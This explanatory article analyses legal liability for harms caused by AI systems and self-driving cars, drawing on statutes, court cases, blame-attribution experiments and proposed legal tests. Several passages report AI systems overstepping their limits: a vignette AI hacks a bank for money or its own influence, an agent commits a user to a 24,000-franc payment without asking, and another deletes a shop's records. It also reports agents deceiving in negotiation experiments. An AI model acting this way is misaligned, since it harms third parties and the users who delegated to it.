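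The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of personal data files. Ruth could claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder but not for fright. Derek Mobley could not use it to sue Workday, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. Hugging Face could not claim under it either, because only natural persons can.

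### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers only automated vehicles and deals mainly with criminal offences. Its rules on users come into force only when ministers decide.

The government must first authorise the car. To pass the self-driving test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the car must have a feature designed or adapted to let it travel autonomously, and the feature must be able to do this safely and legally. Each authorisation must specify how the feature switches on and off and the locations and circumstances it is for, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how it drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Autopilot as it was in 2019 would not qualify, because it needed a driver to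 watch the road.

A person in an authorised car becomes its "user-in-charge" when the feature is on and the person is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. While that lasts, the person commits no offence arising from how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the user is not guilty of running it. The immunity has limits:

- It ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed for this runs out, unless the offence results from certain failures by the car itself.
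- It does not cover the user's own condition, such as being drunk, or unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user chooses to leave.
- It does not apply if the feature is running outside its authorised locations or circumstances because someone deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, and the user did this or knew of it.

A user who relies on the immunity has to prove that he was the user-in-charge and that no request to take over had expired.

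The rule on interference does not cover all misuse. An authorised car might have software that drivers could switch on anywhere, as they could with Autopilot. A user who switched it on along an unsuitable country road would break the instructions, but he would not interfere with any equipment, so he would keep his immunity. The company would have to answer for the car driving itself where it should not have. In Florida, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to persuade a jury that allowing this was a defect.

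British law allows the person in the driving seat to argue in their defence that the car was driving itself. California law bars both users and developers from raising this autonomy defence in civil suits. British law can be more lenient because its statute already makes a company responsible.

### One tailgating car under the three laws

Suppose Grant is in a car that can drive itself on motorways. Angry that Ellen has overtaken him, he tells the car's voice assistant to stay right behind her and not lose her. The software has learned that short gaps stop other cars from cutting in, so it closes to six metres at 70 mph, a gap of less than a fifth of a second. Ellen brakes for a queue, and the car hits her. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $200,000, and a court values her pain at $300,000. The company says that Grant gave the order and that none of its staff ever told the car to leave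 only six metres.

In California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the car chose the gap autonomously, but it could argue that Grant was at fault. If the jury put 60 per cent of the fault on the company and 40 per cent on Grant, the company could owe Ellen all of the $200,000 for economic losses, because California still makes defendants jointly liable for those. It would owe only 60 per cent of the $300,000 for non-economic losses, making $380,000 in total. Ellen would have to collect the other $120,000 from Grant.

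Under the European directive, Ellen would have to show that a car that tailgates on command is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which should not be difficult. The company would argue that Grant's order was unlawful and so not a reasonably foreseeable use. If the court found a defect anyway, Grant's order would not reduce the company's liability, so it would owe the full $500,000. It could then try to recover some of that money from Grant under national law.

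In Britain, the main question would be whether Grant was controlling the car. A prosecutor would argue that he controlled it by ordering it to stay close to Ellen. If a court disagreed, Grant would be immune from prosecution for the dangerous driving he had asked for, because none of the exceptions covers a spoken instruction. He might still be guilty of an offence that doesn't depend on how the car drove, such as harassment. The company would have to explain to the regulator why its car had obeyed him. Ellen would be compensated under an earlier statute, passed in 2018, which generally makes the insurer pay when a car injures someone while driving itself.

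| | California | EU directive | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company blame the machine? | No, but it can argue that the harm was unforeseeable | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect | No, it answers for how the car drives |
| Can the company blame Grant? | Yes, which reduces what it owes for pain | Not to reduce what it owes Ellen | Only if he was controlling the car or an exception applies |
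| Can Grant blame the machine? | No | The directive does not cover him | Yes, if he was the user-in-charge |

The British drafters seem to have been thinking of inattentive passengers more than malicious ones. Immunity based on who controls the car makes sense for a passenger reading a newspaper, but much less sense once people can direct the car in ordinary speech.

### The White House and third parties' crimes

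No comparable federal statute exists in the United States, and the proposals conflict. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, recommends that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It would also stop states from regulating AI development, but they could still enforce general laws against developers, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

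The two parts are hard to fit together, because tort law is among the most general kinds of law. If "penalize" means only fines and criminal punishment, the suits over the shootings in Florida and British Columbia could continue. If it includes damages, a developer might escape liability for a crime that it had carelessly made easier, even if the crime was foreseeable. That result would be close to the old rule that a criminal act always supersedes an earlier fault. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks the recommendation's scope is unclear. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares the recommendation's purpose to that of Section 230, since it would break the chain of liability between the developer and a user's bad acts, but notes that the recommendation stops short of full immunity.

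Even a broad version would not affect many claims. Suicide is not a crime in the United States, so Adam Raine's parents could argue that their case involves no third party's unlawful conduct. There is also no third party when a company's own model escapes from a test. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* notes that the framework does not address out-of-control AI agents.

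### Proposals for more liability

Some senators want to fill that gap. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September 2026, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summarised his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported. He said it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the day after the hearing that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the bill.

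Hawley's bill makes each party responsible for its own fault, so a user's recklessness would not automatically excuse the developer. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, the standard state tort law already uses. The bill would probably add most where tort law is weak, such as in cases of purely financial loss, or where hacking law is unclear about who acted.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already hold AI companies accountable. He warned that hacking laws might not work as well, because they require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Courts would then not have to decide what anyone at the company intended or should have known, but they would still need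 a rule for deciding which harms to attribute to the developer and which to the user.

Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, Trump had met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

On 8 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for a tougher rule that would impose criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026). It would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in the state (WUWF, *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting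 crimes*, 2026). Uthmeier has accused OpenAI of facilitating the Florida State University shooting (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

Existing accomplice law bases punishment on knowledge rather than control. The spoofing case against Jitesh Thakkar, for instance, depended on what he knew, although he had designed the program. If "practical control" replaced knowledge, a developer could be guilty of helping with a crime that none of its employees had heard of. That test would distinguish a chatbot's developer from a shop that merely resells access to it, but it would exclude few developers, since a company that trains a model and runs it on its own servers controls all four things Uthmeier listed. A fairer version would also require that the company knew its safeguards were failing and left them unchanged.

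Florida legislators have also considered the opposite approach, in the failed bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. If Congress adopted the White House's recommendation, Uthmeier's plan would be one of the first state laws at risk, because it would punish a developer for a crime that someone else committed with its chatbot.

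## Experiments on how people blame users, AI systems and developers

California bars defendants from blaming the software, so jurors must divide the fault among people and companies. Jurors seldom explain their verdicts, so researchers study how people assign blame by giving volunteers an invented case and asking who caused the harm. In the experiment whose case was closest to the mere-tool defence, volunteers blamed a careless developer heavily even though a criminal had ordered the developer's system to do the harm. None of the experiments covered the harder case of a user who wants the harm and leaves the method to the system.

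### Henry Brown and the hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. A user had talked to the system beforehand. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss, how well each could have foreseen it and how much blame each deserved. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI, an everyday version of the but-for test.

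In the first experiment, 50 people read that Henry had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. They rated the AI 80 as a cause and Henry 42.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied what Carro and Lagnado call AI agency, meaning who set the goal and who chose the means. In the low-agency story, Henry chose both, telling the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. The medium-agency story was the same as the first story. In the high-agency story, Henry only mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign, and the AI decided that wealth would increase its own influence and hacked the bank to get it. In the third experiment, another 160 people read stories in which the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

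| What happened | Henry as cause | AI as cause | Blame on Henry | Blame on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Henry mentioned his campaign and the AI did the rest | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told Henry to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and Henry chose hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

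When Henry ordered the hacking, participants saw him as the main cause. The effect size, which is the average gap between his ratings and the AI's divided by how much that gap varied between participants, was 0.52 for cause and 0.96 for blame. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the AI chose the hacking, participants rated it about 30 points higher than Henry, with effect sizes for cause of 0.69 at medium agency and 0.58 at high agency. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants still gave Henry a causal rating of 48 when he had asked for nothing.

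Participants also judged a person more harshly than an AI for the same act. Henry got a blame score of 94 when he chose to hack the bank, and the AI got 74 when it made the same choice. When one simply obeyed the other, participants blamed Henry more, whether he had given the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to refuse an order, whereas a man can ignore a chatbot that tells him to rob a bank. This is close to the intuition behind the mere-tool defence. But participants still gave the obedient AI a blame score of 47, which suggests they did not see it as only a tool.

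But the second experiment changed two things at once. Henry was a criminal in the version where he chose the means, but had done nothing illegal in the version where the AI chose them. The ratings may have changed because the AI had more autonomy or because Henry was innocent. Cole, the landlord who told a system to get money out of Ruth, falls between the two versions because he had a bad aim but left the method to the software. A fair test would keep the user's bad aim the same and change only who chose the method.

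### Adding a careless developer

The fourth experiment, with 159 people, added the AI's developer. In one story, Henry ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though its own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, Henry asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked, and the developer had skimped on tests that could have predicted the problem.

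| | Cause, Henry ordered the hacking | Blame, Henry ordered the hacking | Cause, AI chose hacking | Blame, AI chose hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

The developer's ratings barely depended on whether Henry was a criminal. Participants rated the developer almost as much a cause as the man who had ordered the crime, and the difference just missed statistical significance. They also thought the developer was better able than Henry to foresee the loss (81 to 71). These results fit section 449 of the Restatement, under which a crime does not excuse a defendant whose fault was failing to guard against it. But a developer that knows of a danger and ignores it has behaved worse than one that tests too little. In the first story, Henry's malice may have lowered the developer's ratings while the developer's knowledge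 of the danger raised them.

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding a developer lowers people's ratings of the user but not of the AI. For cause and blame, their figures support this only where the AI chose the means. In that case, adding a developer lowered Henry's rating as a cause from 51 to 38 and his blame rating from 50 to 36. When he had ordered the hacking, neither rating fell, though participants thought him somewhat less able to foresee the loss (71 with a developer, 81 without).

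Even the first result is shaky, because it compares separate groups who read slightly different stories. Only the story without a developer mentioned Henry's political campaign. The first experiment had neither a campaign nor a developer, and Henry's rating there was 42, only four points higher than with a developer. But the story with a developer also gave Henry an extra fault, leaving the AI unsupervised, which might have hidden part of the developer's effect.

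Where Henry had ordered the hacking, participants put the chance that the loss would have happened anyway at 59 out of 100 without him and 29 without the developer. A strict but-for test would make the developer the stronger cause, but participants rated Henry as a slightly stronger one. Ordinary judgments of cause seem to include a good deal of moral disapproval, so jurors need instructions to separate causation from disapproval.

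In the fifth experiment, 160 people read that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model, 78 to 69. When Henry had ordered the hacking, the gap was five points and could easily be due to chance. The difference could matter where one company supplies the model and another builds the agent around it. Henry's rating fell to 25 in the story where he had asked only for money, although his request was the same as before. If that result holds up, a user's lawyer has good reason to explain the software's architecture to the jury in detail.

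### Cars with two drivers

Earlier experiments on shared control concerned cars. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) described five experiments conducted on nearly 5,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. In most of the stories, a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian, and either driver could be a person or a machine.

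When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first two experiments. They gave a machine main driver a blame score of 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

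Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggested that federal safety rules might have to compensate. Comparing the experiments makes this prediction look weaker. The gap was 11 points when participants read a mock news article about the crash, but under three points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 did so. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the blame on the driver, but its award of $242.57 million was not lenient.

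In other studies, by contrast, people blamed users less than manufacturers. A study in *Risk Analysis* found that people blame a car's automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on the manufacturers and the government.

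People may blame manufacturers even when their cars have done nothing wrong. PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* describes how people who read about such a crash notice that the occupant was not in control and imagine what might have happened if he had been. In all of these results, people blame the occupant less once the car does all the driving. The results differ for cars that share the driving, as cars using Autopilot did.

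### What happens to the software's share

The participants in the bank experiments could give everyone a high rating, but a jury that compares fault has to divide 100 per cent of the fault and can't assign any to the software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what people do under that constraint. They gave 199 Americans a short lesson on carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability, and asked each of them to judge two of four accidents involving generative AI. In one accident, an AI agent fixing a restaurant's website deleted a neighbouring shop's records. In another, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which trained on it and reproduced passages for strangers, and the friend lost a $100,000 book deal.

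Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI a share in at least one case. These participants were not noticeably more likely than the others to think that AI systems can plan or feel pain. The researchers then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

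In the case of the novel, three participants had begun with the same answer: 10 per cent for the author, 40 for the company, 35 for the editor and 15 for the AI. Their second answers differed, and the difference would matter to the author in a state where each defendant pays only its own share:

| | Author | Company | Editor | Author's award | Company's part of the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
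| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the editor had no money, the author would collect only the amount in the last column. Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of the AI's share to the victim or the user "blame leakage", and found it in 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. That figure is based on the assumption that the company should absorb the AI's whole share, so it includes the second participant, who only scaled up the other shares in proportion, as American courts often do when one party cannot pay. Without such cases, the figure is 27 per cent. This seems fairer, though it may include some participants who simply changed their minds, since no comparison group reconsidered the case with the AI still on the list.

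Given this finding, if California's statute bars jurors from assigning a share of the blame to the software, they will probably assign some of that share to the victim, which reduces the victim's award. Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. If the editor had no money, the third participant's author could then collect the whole $75,000 from the company instead of only $30,000. But the rule would not restore the $15,000 already deducted from the author's award.

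One worry about that proposal is that jurors would invent a little fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last stage, two-thirds of the participants learned a rule with a threshold, under which a small change in percentages could decide whether the victim got paid, and a calculator showed them the result. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without a threshold. One participant raised the company's share from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, enough to make it liable for everything, on the assumption that the company had promised to keep the novel safe. The story never mentioned such a promise.

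Nguyen and colleagues find the small numbers reassuring, but they also cite less reassuring evidence from real trials. Juries are less likely to find a victim more than half at fault in states where such a victim recovers nothing.

### What real jurors hear

Researchers who use vignettes tell participants what happened. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, but in a trial the two sides would call experts to argue about that for days. In *Benavides*, the parties disagreed about whether a better design would have kept George McGee's eyes on the road. Experiments that fix the facts in advance cannot show how jurors resolve such a dispute, or how they react to a grieving family, a chief executive on the witness stand or a company's internal emails.

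General attitudes are an even poorer guide to how jurors would decide a case. In a survey of 1,010 jury-eligible Americans by the trial consultancy DOAR (2026), two-thirds supported liability for suicides linked to chatbots. But a juror in the Raine family's suit would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, after hearing OpenAI argue that he had been suicidal for years.

The study by Nguyen and colleagues was closer to a real trial, but its participants all had university degrees, took about 48 minutes and decided alone. Real jurors argue with one another, and a few confident ones may change the result. The judge also tells them which questions to answer. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the jurors had to decide whether careless design was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not rate its contribution on a scale of 100. Awad and colleagues accept that instructions and expert witnesses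 can correct some, but not all, of jurors' biases. They also point out that people's answers to invented cases differ from real behaviour mainly when they predict their own actions, and less when they judge someone else, as jurors do.

The experiments may be more useful to judges than to anyone trying to predict a verdict. The Buffalo families lost without a trial because New York's highest court held that no reasonable jury could trace the murders to the design of the social media sites. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated a developer 78 out of 100 as a cause of a crime that someone else had ordered. This is some evidence that reasonable people can see a careless company as a cause of a deliberate crime, but the participants had no legal instructions and were told that the developer had known of the danger.

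## Proposed tests for where the line falls, applied to the cases

Legal scholars and a think tank have proposed at least five tests for deciding when responsibility for an AI system's harm should move from the user to the developer. The tests use different criteria, such as the user's instructions, the system's autonomy or the purpose evident in its design. The decided cases are a good check on them. A test that conflicts with a ruling can still be right, because the court may have made a mistake, but one that conflicts with most rulings needs a strong argument behind it.

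### The cases side by side

In this table, the "act" is the last step before the harm. For cases that have not gone to trial, the entries mostly follow the plaintiff's allegations.

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who or what carried out the act? | Could the developer have stepped in? | Was the misuse foreseeable? | Stage and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | The driver | The driver; Autopilot chose small steering movements | The driver and Autopilot | Yes, with a stricter lockout | Yes, after 23 lapses | Jury verdict against Tesla, now on appeal |
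| *USA v. Coscia* | The trader | The trader | The program | The programmer could have refused the job | The trader intended it | Conviction, affirmed on appeal |
| *USA v. Thakkar* | The customer | The customer | The program | Only before delivery | In general, though Thakkar's knowledge was in dispute | Acquittal on one count, hung jury on two |
| *Quoine v. B2C2* | The trading firm | Its director, in advance | The program | Yes, but nobody was watching | No misuse | Final appeal; the trades were binding |
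| *Risley v. Uniswap* | Unknown sellers | The sellers | The exchange's code | Yes, the investors said | In general | Dismissal |
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* | The terrorist group | The group and its gunman | The gunman | Yes, by removing the group | In general | Dismissal |
| *Patterson v. Meta* | The gunman | The gunman; the feeds chose what he saw | The gunman | Yes, by changing the feeds | No, by four votes to three | Dismissal |
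| *Doe v. Meta* | The attackers | The attackers; an algorithm chose which posts to promote | The attackers | Yes, by changing the algorithm | Not decided | Dismissal |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* | TikTok | The algorithm | The child, copying the video | Yes, by changing the feed | Very likely | Appeals court revived the suit |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | The companies | Their designers | The apps | Yes | Yes | Jury verdict against both companies, now on appeal |
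| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | In dispute | The chatbot wrote its replies | The user | Yes | Very likely | Survived a motion to dismiss, then settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | In dispute | In dispute | The user | Yes, after its software flagged his messages | Very likely | No ruling yet |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | The employers | Workday's software | Workday's software | Yes | No misuse | Survived a motion to dismiss; still pending |
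| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The customer | The Assistant | The customer's browser | Yes, since its servers guided each step | Amazon had objected in advance | Appeals court lifted the injunction; still pending |

### Following the user's instructions

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, distinguishes three kinds of interaction between a person and an AI system, and matches each to law that courts already apply:

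- In pure tool use, the person controls every step, as with a calculator. The ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the system divide the work. If the person sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it, Yao applies the law on independent contractors. If the system gives advice and the person carries it out, Yao applies the law on professional negligence and misleading information.
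- In autonomous drift, the system replaces the person's goal with another. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic, so the user is no longer responsible. The developer is strictly liable for selling a system that could wander off unchecked, so the victim still has someone to sue.

A judge would classify the particular step that caused the harm, not the whole incident, by looking in the system's log for the answers to four questions:

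1. Did the person give the system a goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded sub-goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the person had granted?
4. Did the system do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting a third party, without asking first?

Yao takes one example from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The sponsorship was a way of reaching the goal he had set, but he had not authorised the payment and the agent did not ask, so the case is collaborative planning with an unauthorised step. Someone who leaves the method to a contractor is generally not liable for it, so Yao would put the responsibility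 on whoever built or deployed an agent that could promise such sums without a spending cap. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent sign contracts for him, he would share the blame.

The test works well for the simpler cases in the table. Coscia, Thakkar's customer and the Uniswap sellers were using tools, and responsibility stayed with them, though the Uniswap plaintiffs could not identify the sellers. Autopilot also counts as a tool, since George McGee chose the road and the speed. The jury held Tesla liable under ordinary product law, as Yao would expect.

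Social media feeds fit the framework less well. Nylah Anderson gave TikTok no goal, so her case looks most like drift, although the algorithm did what TikTok had built it to do. In *Perplexity*, the customer set the goal and the Assistant chose the steps. Yao's contractor rule would point towards the developer if one of those steps caused harm, but the Ninth Circuit thought the customer was probably the one acting. The judges left tort claims open, so this is more a difference between two areas of law than a contradiction. Yao acknowledges nobody has yet tested the framework against judicial outcomes.

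### Grading the system

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, applies the logic of British vehicle law to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by how open-ended their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can use outside systems. At levels 1 and 2, the user is mostly responsible. At level 5, where a person has few chances to intervene, the developer is mostly responsible, and strict liability may be appropriate.

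In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to shift to developers at level 3, but in the main text it stays with the user at that level. This matters because an agent that plans its own steps but asks before spending money would probably be somewhere in the middle of the scale.

Interface's scale explains why Thakkar and Uniswap escaped liability, but it gets several other cases wrong. Autopilot, infinite scroll and Workday's scoring software do fairly narrow jobs, yet Tesla, Meta and Workday lost important rulings. Perplexity's Assistant would rank higher than any of them, but Perplexity won. The scale grades autonomy, so it can miss bad design in a simple product.

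British vehicle law also depends on government authorisation, which AI agents do not need. Interface acknowledges this difference and warns that users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape all liability. It would not fully exempt either users or developers. The scale may be more useful as an incentive than as a test for courts. If the law were stricter about level 5, developers would have a reason to build agents that stop for approval.

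### Reading purpose and care from the design

Courts cannot look inside a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that judges can therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether software can intend anything. They would consider five factors:

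- how far the system went beyond what a person had directed;
- whether it kept pursuing an aim and adapted to obstacles;
- whether its designers meant it to win people's trust or affection;
- whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did;
- whether it operated in a risky setting, such as healthcare, or dealt with children.

Only people or companies would be held responsible, never the software. In experiments by Gervais and Nay, AI agents never abandoned their assigned goal in 50 trials in which one obstacle followed another, and agents in a negotiation experiment used deception. They argue that such findings make it harder for a company to say it did not know what its agents might do, and that a company that refuses to test a system in a high-risk setting may be wilfully blind. This argument would help prosecutors against the operator who never reads the records of a program that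 taught itself to spoof, but they would still have to prove an intent to cancel orders.

Gervais and Nay cite *Anderson* and *Garcia* as signs that judges are looking past the "neutral tool" defence. But *Anderson* covered only videos the child had not searched for, and *Garcia* settled after an early ruling. About ten weeks after their paper appeared, the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant "a tool, not a person", although it took the initiative and kept going until it finished the task. Gervais and Nay say a system might meet the standard for intent in tort but not in criminal law, and the hacking statute is criminal. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes their test hard to prove wrong. Their five factors also have no weights, like the six considerations in section 442 of the Restatement. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the Jones Walker lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues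 (2026), who admire the paper, recommend the factors for organising evidence, not as an established test.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring how far a system functions like an intentional actor by its purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. This could make the inquiry less vague, but a court would still have to decide which person or company should answer for the system's purpose.

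*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats a system's design as evidence about the people who built it. What they built it to pursue is evidence of their intent, what it could predict is evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. The jury in *Coscia* similarly inferred the trader's intent from his program's cancellation rules.

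Mukherjee and Chang then draw a graph in which each person, company and AI system is a point and each influence is an arrow, rated heavy, moderate or light. Software bears no blame, so they trace responsibility back through it to people and companies. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. If the developer rewarded the system mainly for gathering data, ignored its logged warnings about infringement and gave it only a simple list of blocked sites, the developer's arrow is heavy and the user's is light. If the user instead tells the system to get around a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows are heavy. Mukherjee and Chang say that the user's prompt could then be a superseding cause, but that the developer might still be liable.

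This test is the most practical for a full trial because lawyers can use it to work out which documents to request. It also covers deployers. In a settled case over SafeRent, whose software scored prospective tenants, Mukherjee and Chang treat the landlord's choice of a flawed tool as a separate fault. But their test has three problems.

One problem with asking what a developer should have foreseen is hindsight. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim about 20 feet because its software had misclassified the collision. Mukherjee and Chang cite Cruise's later investigation and recall as evidence of what the company should have known. They also cite a federal agency's brief in *Mobley* to show that Workday had notice of the risk of bias, but the brief was filed during the lawsuit, so it can't show what Workday should have foreseen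 beforehand.

Their test for foresight also has no obvious limit. They suggest that a developer who trains a model on data reflecting known risks cannot claim ignorance of those risks. If a model is trained on much of the internet, its data covers nearly every crime, so on a broad reading almost any crime it helped with would be foreseeable.

The last problem is that neither Mukherjee and Chang's graph nor Yao's four questions can do much before the parties have to hand over documents. Seven of the rulings in the table came before then, on motions to dismiss. Yao would count missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them, but this too helps only plaintiffs whose cases reach discovery.

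### Getting the case to a jury

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) aims to stop judges from ending these cases too early. American courts differ on whether a plaintiff must show that the harm was foreseeable to establish a duty of care. Oregon courts effectively presume a duty, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there is a strong policy reason against it. New York judges look closely at the particular facts, so a developer may win early by arguing that nobody could have predicted the exact failure.

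Abungu would have such judges ask only whether someone suffered a personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not want) or malfunction. If so, the developer owed a duty, and a jury would decide whether it was careless and whether the harm was foreseeable. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The family would not have to show that the developer could have predicted that particular scheduling error.

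The justification is that a developer chooses to build a system nobody can fully predict, because it performs better. Abungu argues that developers could use simpler, more transparent models, but nobody could build a comparable agent from a few decision trees. But a company that cannot build a predictable agent can still decide not to sell an unpredictable one for risky work, so a weaker version of the argument still holds.

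None of the cases in the table clearly falls within Abungu's rule, which covers only personal injury and agents that work with little or no human oversight. A widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting comes closer, because OpenAI denies it had any duty to prevent the attack. Under the rule, that argument would fail if ChatGPT counted as an autonomous agent, which is doubtful for a program that mostly answered questions.

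The Buffalo case shows a gap in the proposal. Abungu would leave proximate cause alone because juries generally decide it and treat both sides fairly. But New York's highest court used proximate cause to end *Patterson* without a jury. If judges could no longer dismiss cases for lack of duty, some would probably dismiss them on causation instead.

### The case for leaving the risk with informed users

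Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, agrees that developers are usually best placed to make a system safer. But he thinks that users who understand a system's risks should be responsible for how they use it, in proportion to their ability to make informed choices. His examples are a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate, and a person who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings.

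To illustrate the economic argument, suppose a program that reads X-rays misses a serious fracture in one patient out of 200, and each miss costs the patient $20,000. The expected loss is $100 per patient. If a doctor can catch these misses by spending $30 of her time per patient on a second look, she should do so, and making her liable for skipping it gives her a reason to. If the developer had to pay instead, the doctor would have less reason to check, and the developer might withdraw a program that does more good than harm. Herbosch adds that society benefits from the gradual improvement of such tools in ways their makers can't charge for, so heavy early liability could delay them.

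His argument is strongest for professionals and weakest for ordinary people using complicated products. Herbosch makes the same exception, arguing that it makes no sense to shift responsibility for an autonomous vehicle to a user who cannot understand its risks. The argument also does not free the developer from responsibility for the design. The Florida jury's division of blame fits this view fairly well. McGee knew he had to watch the road but perhaps not how little Autopilot would do if he didn't, and the jury assigned him 67 per cent of the blame.

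The argument is about making people careful, so it is less relevant to a user who wants to hurt someone. That user should pay, but if he has no money, relieving the developer of liability would leave the loss with the victim, who made no choice.

### What separates the companies' wins from their losses

Eleven rulings in the table concern a company or programmer whose software other people used. That count excludes *Coscia* and *Quoine*, because the traders were responsible for their own programs, and *Raine*, which has no ruling yet. In *Benavides*, *K.G.M.*, *Anderson*, *Garcia* and *Mobley*, the company lost at trial or failed to stop the suit. In the other six, the outcome favored the company or programmer. Some of the classifications below are debatable, but changing a few would not alter the overall pattern.

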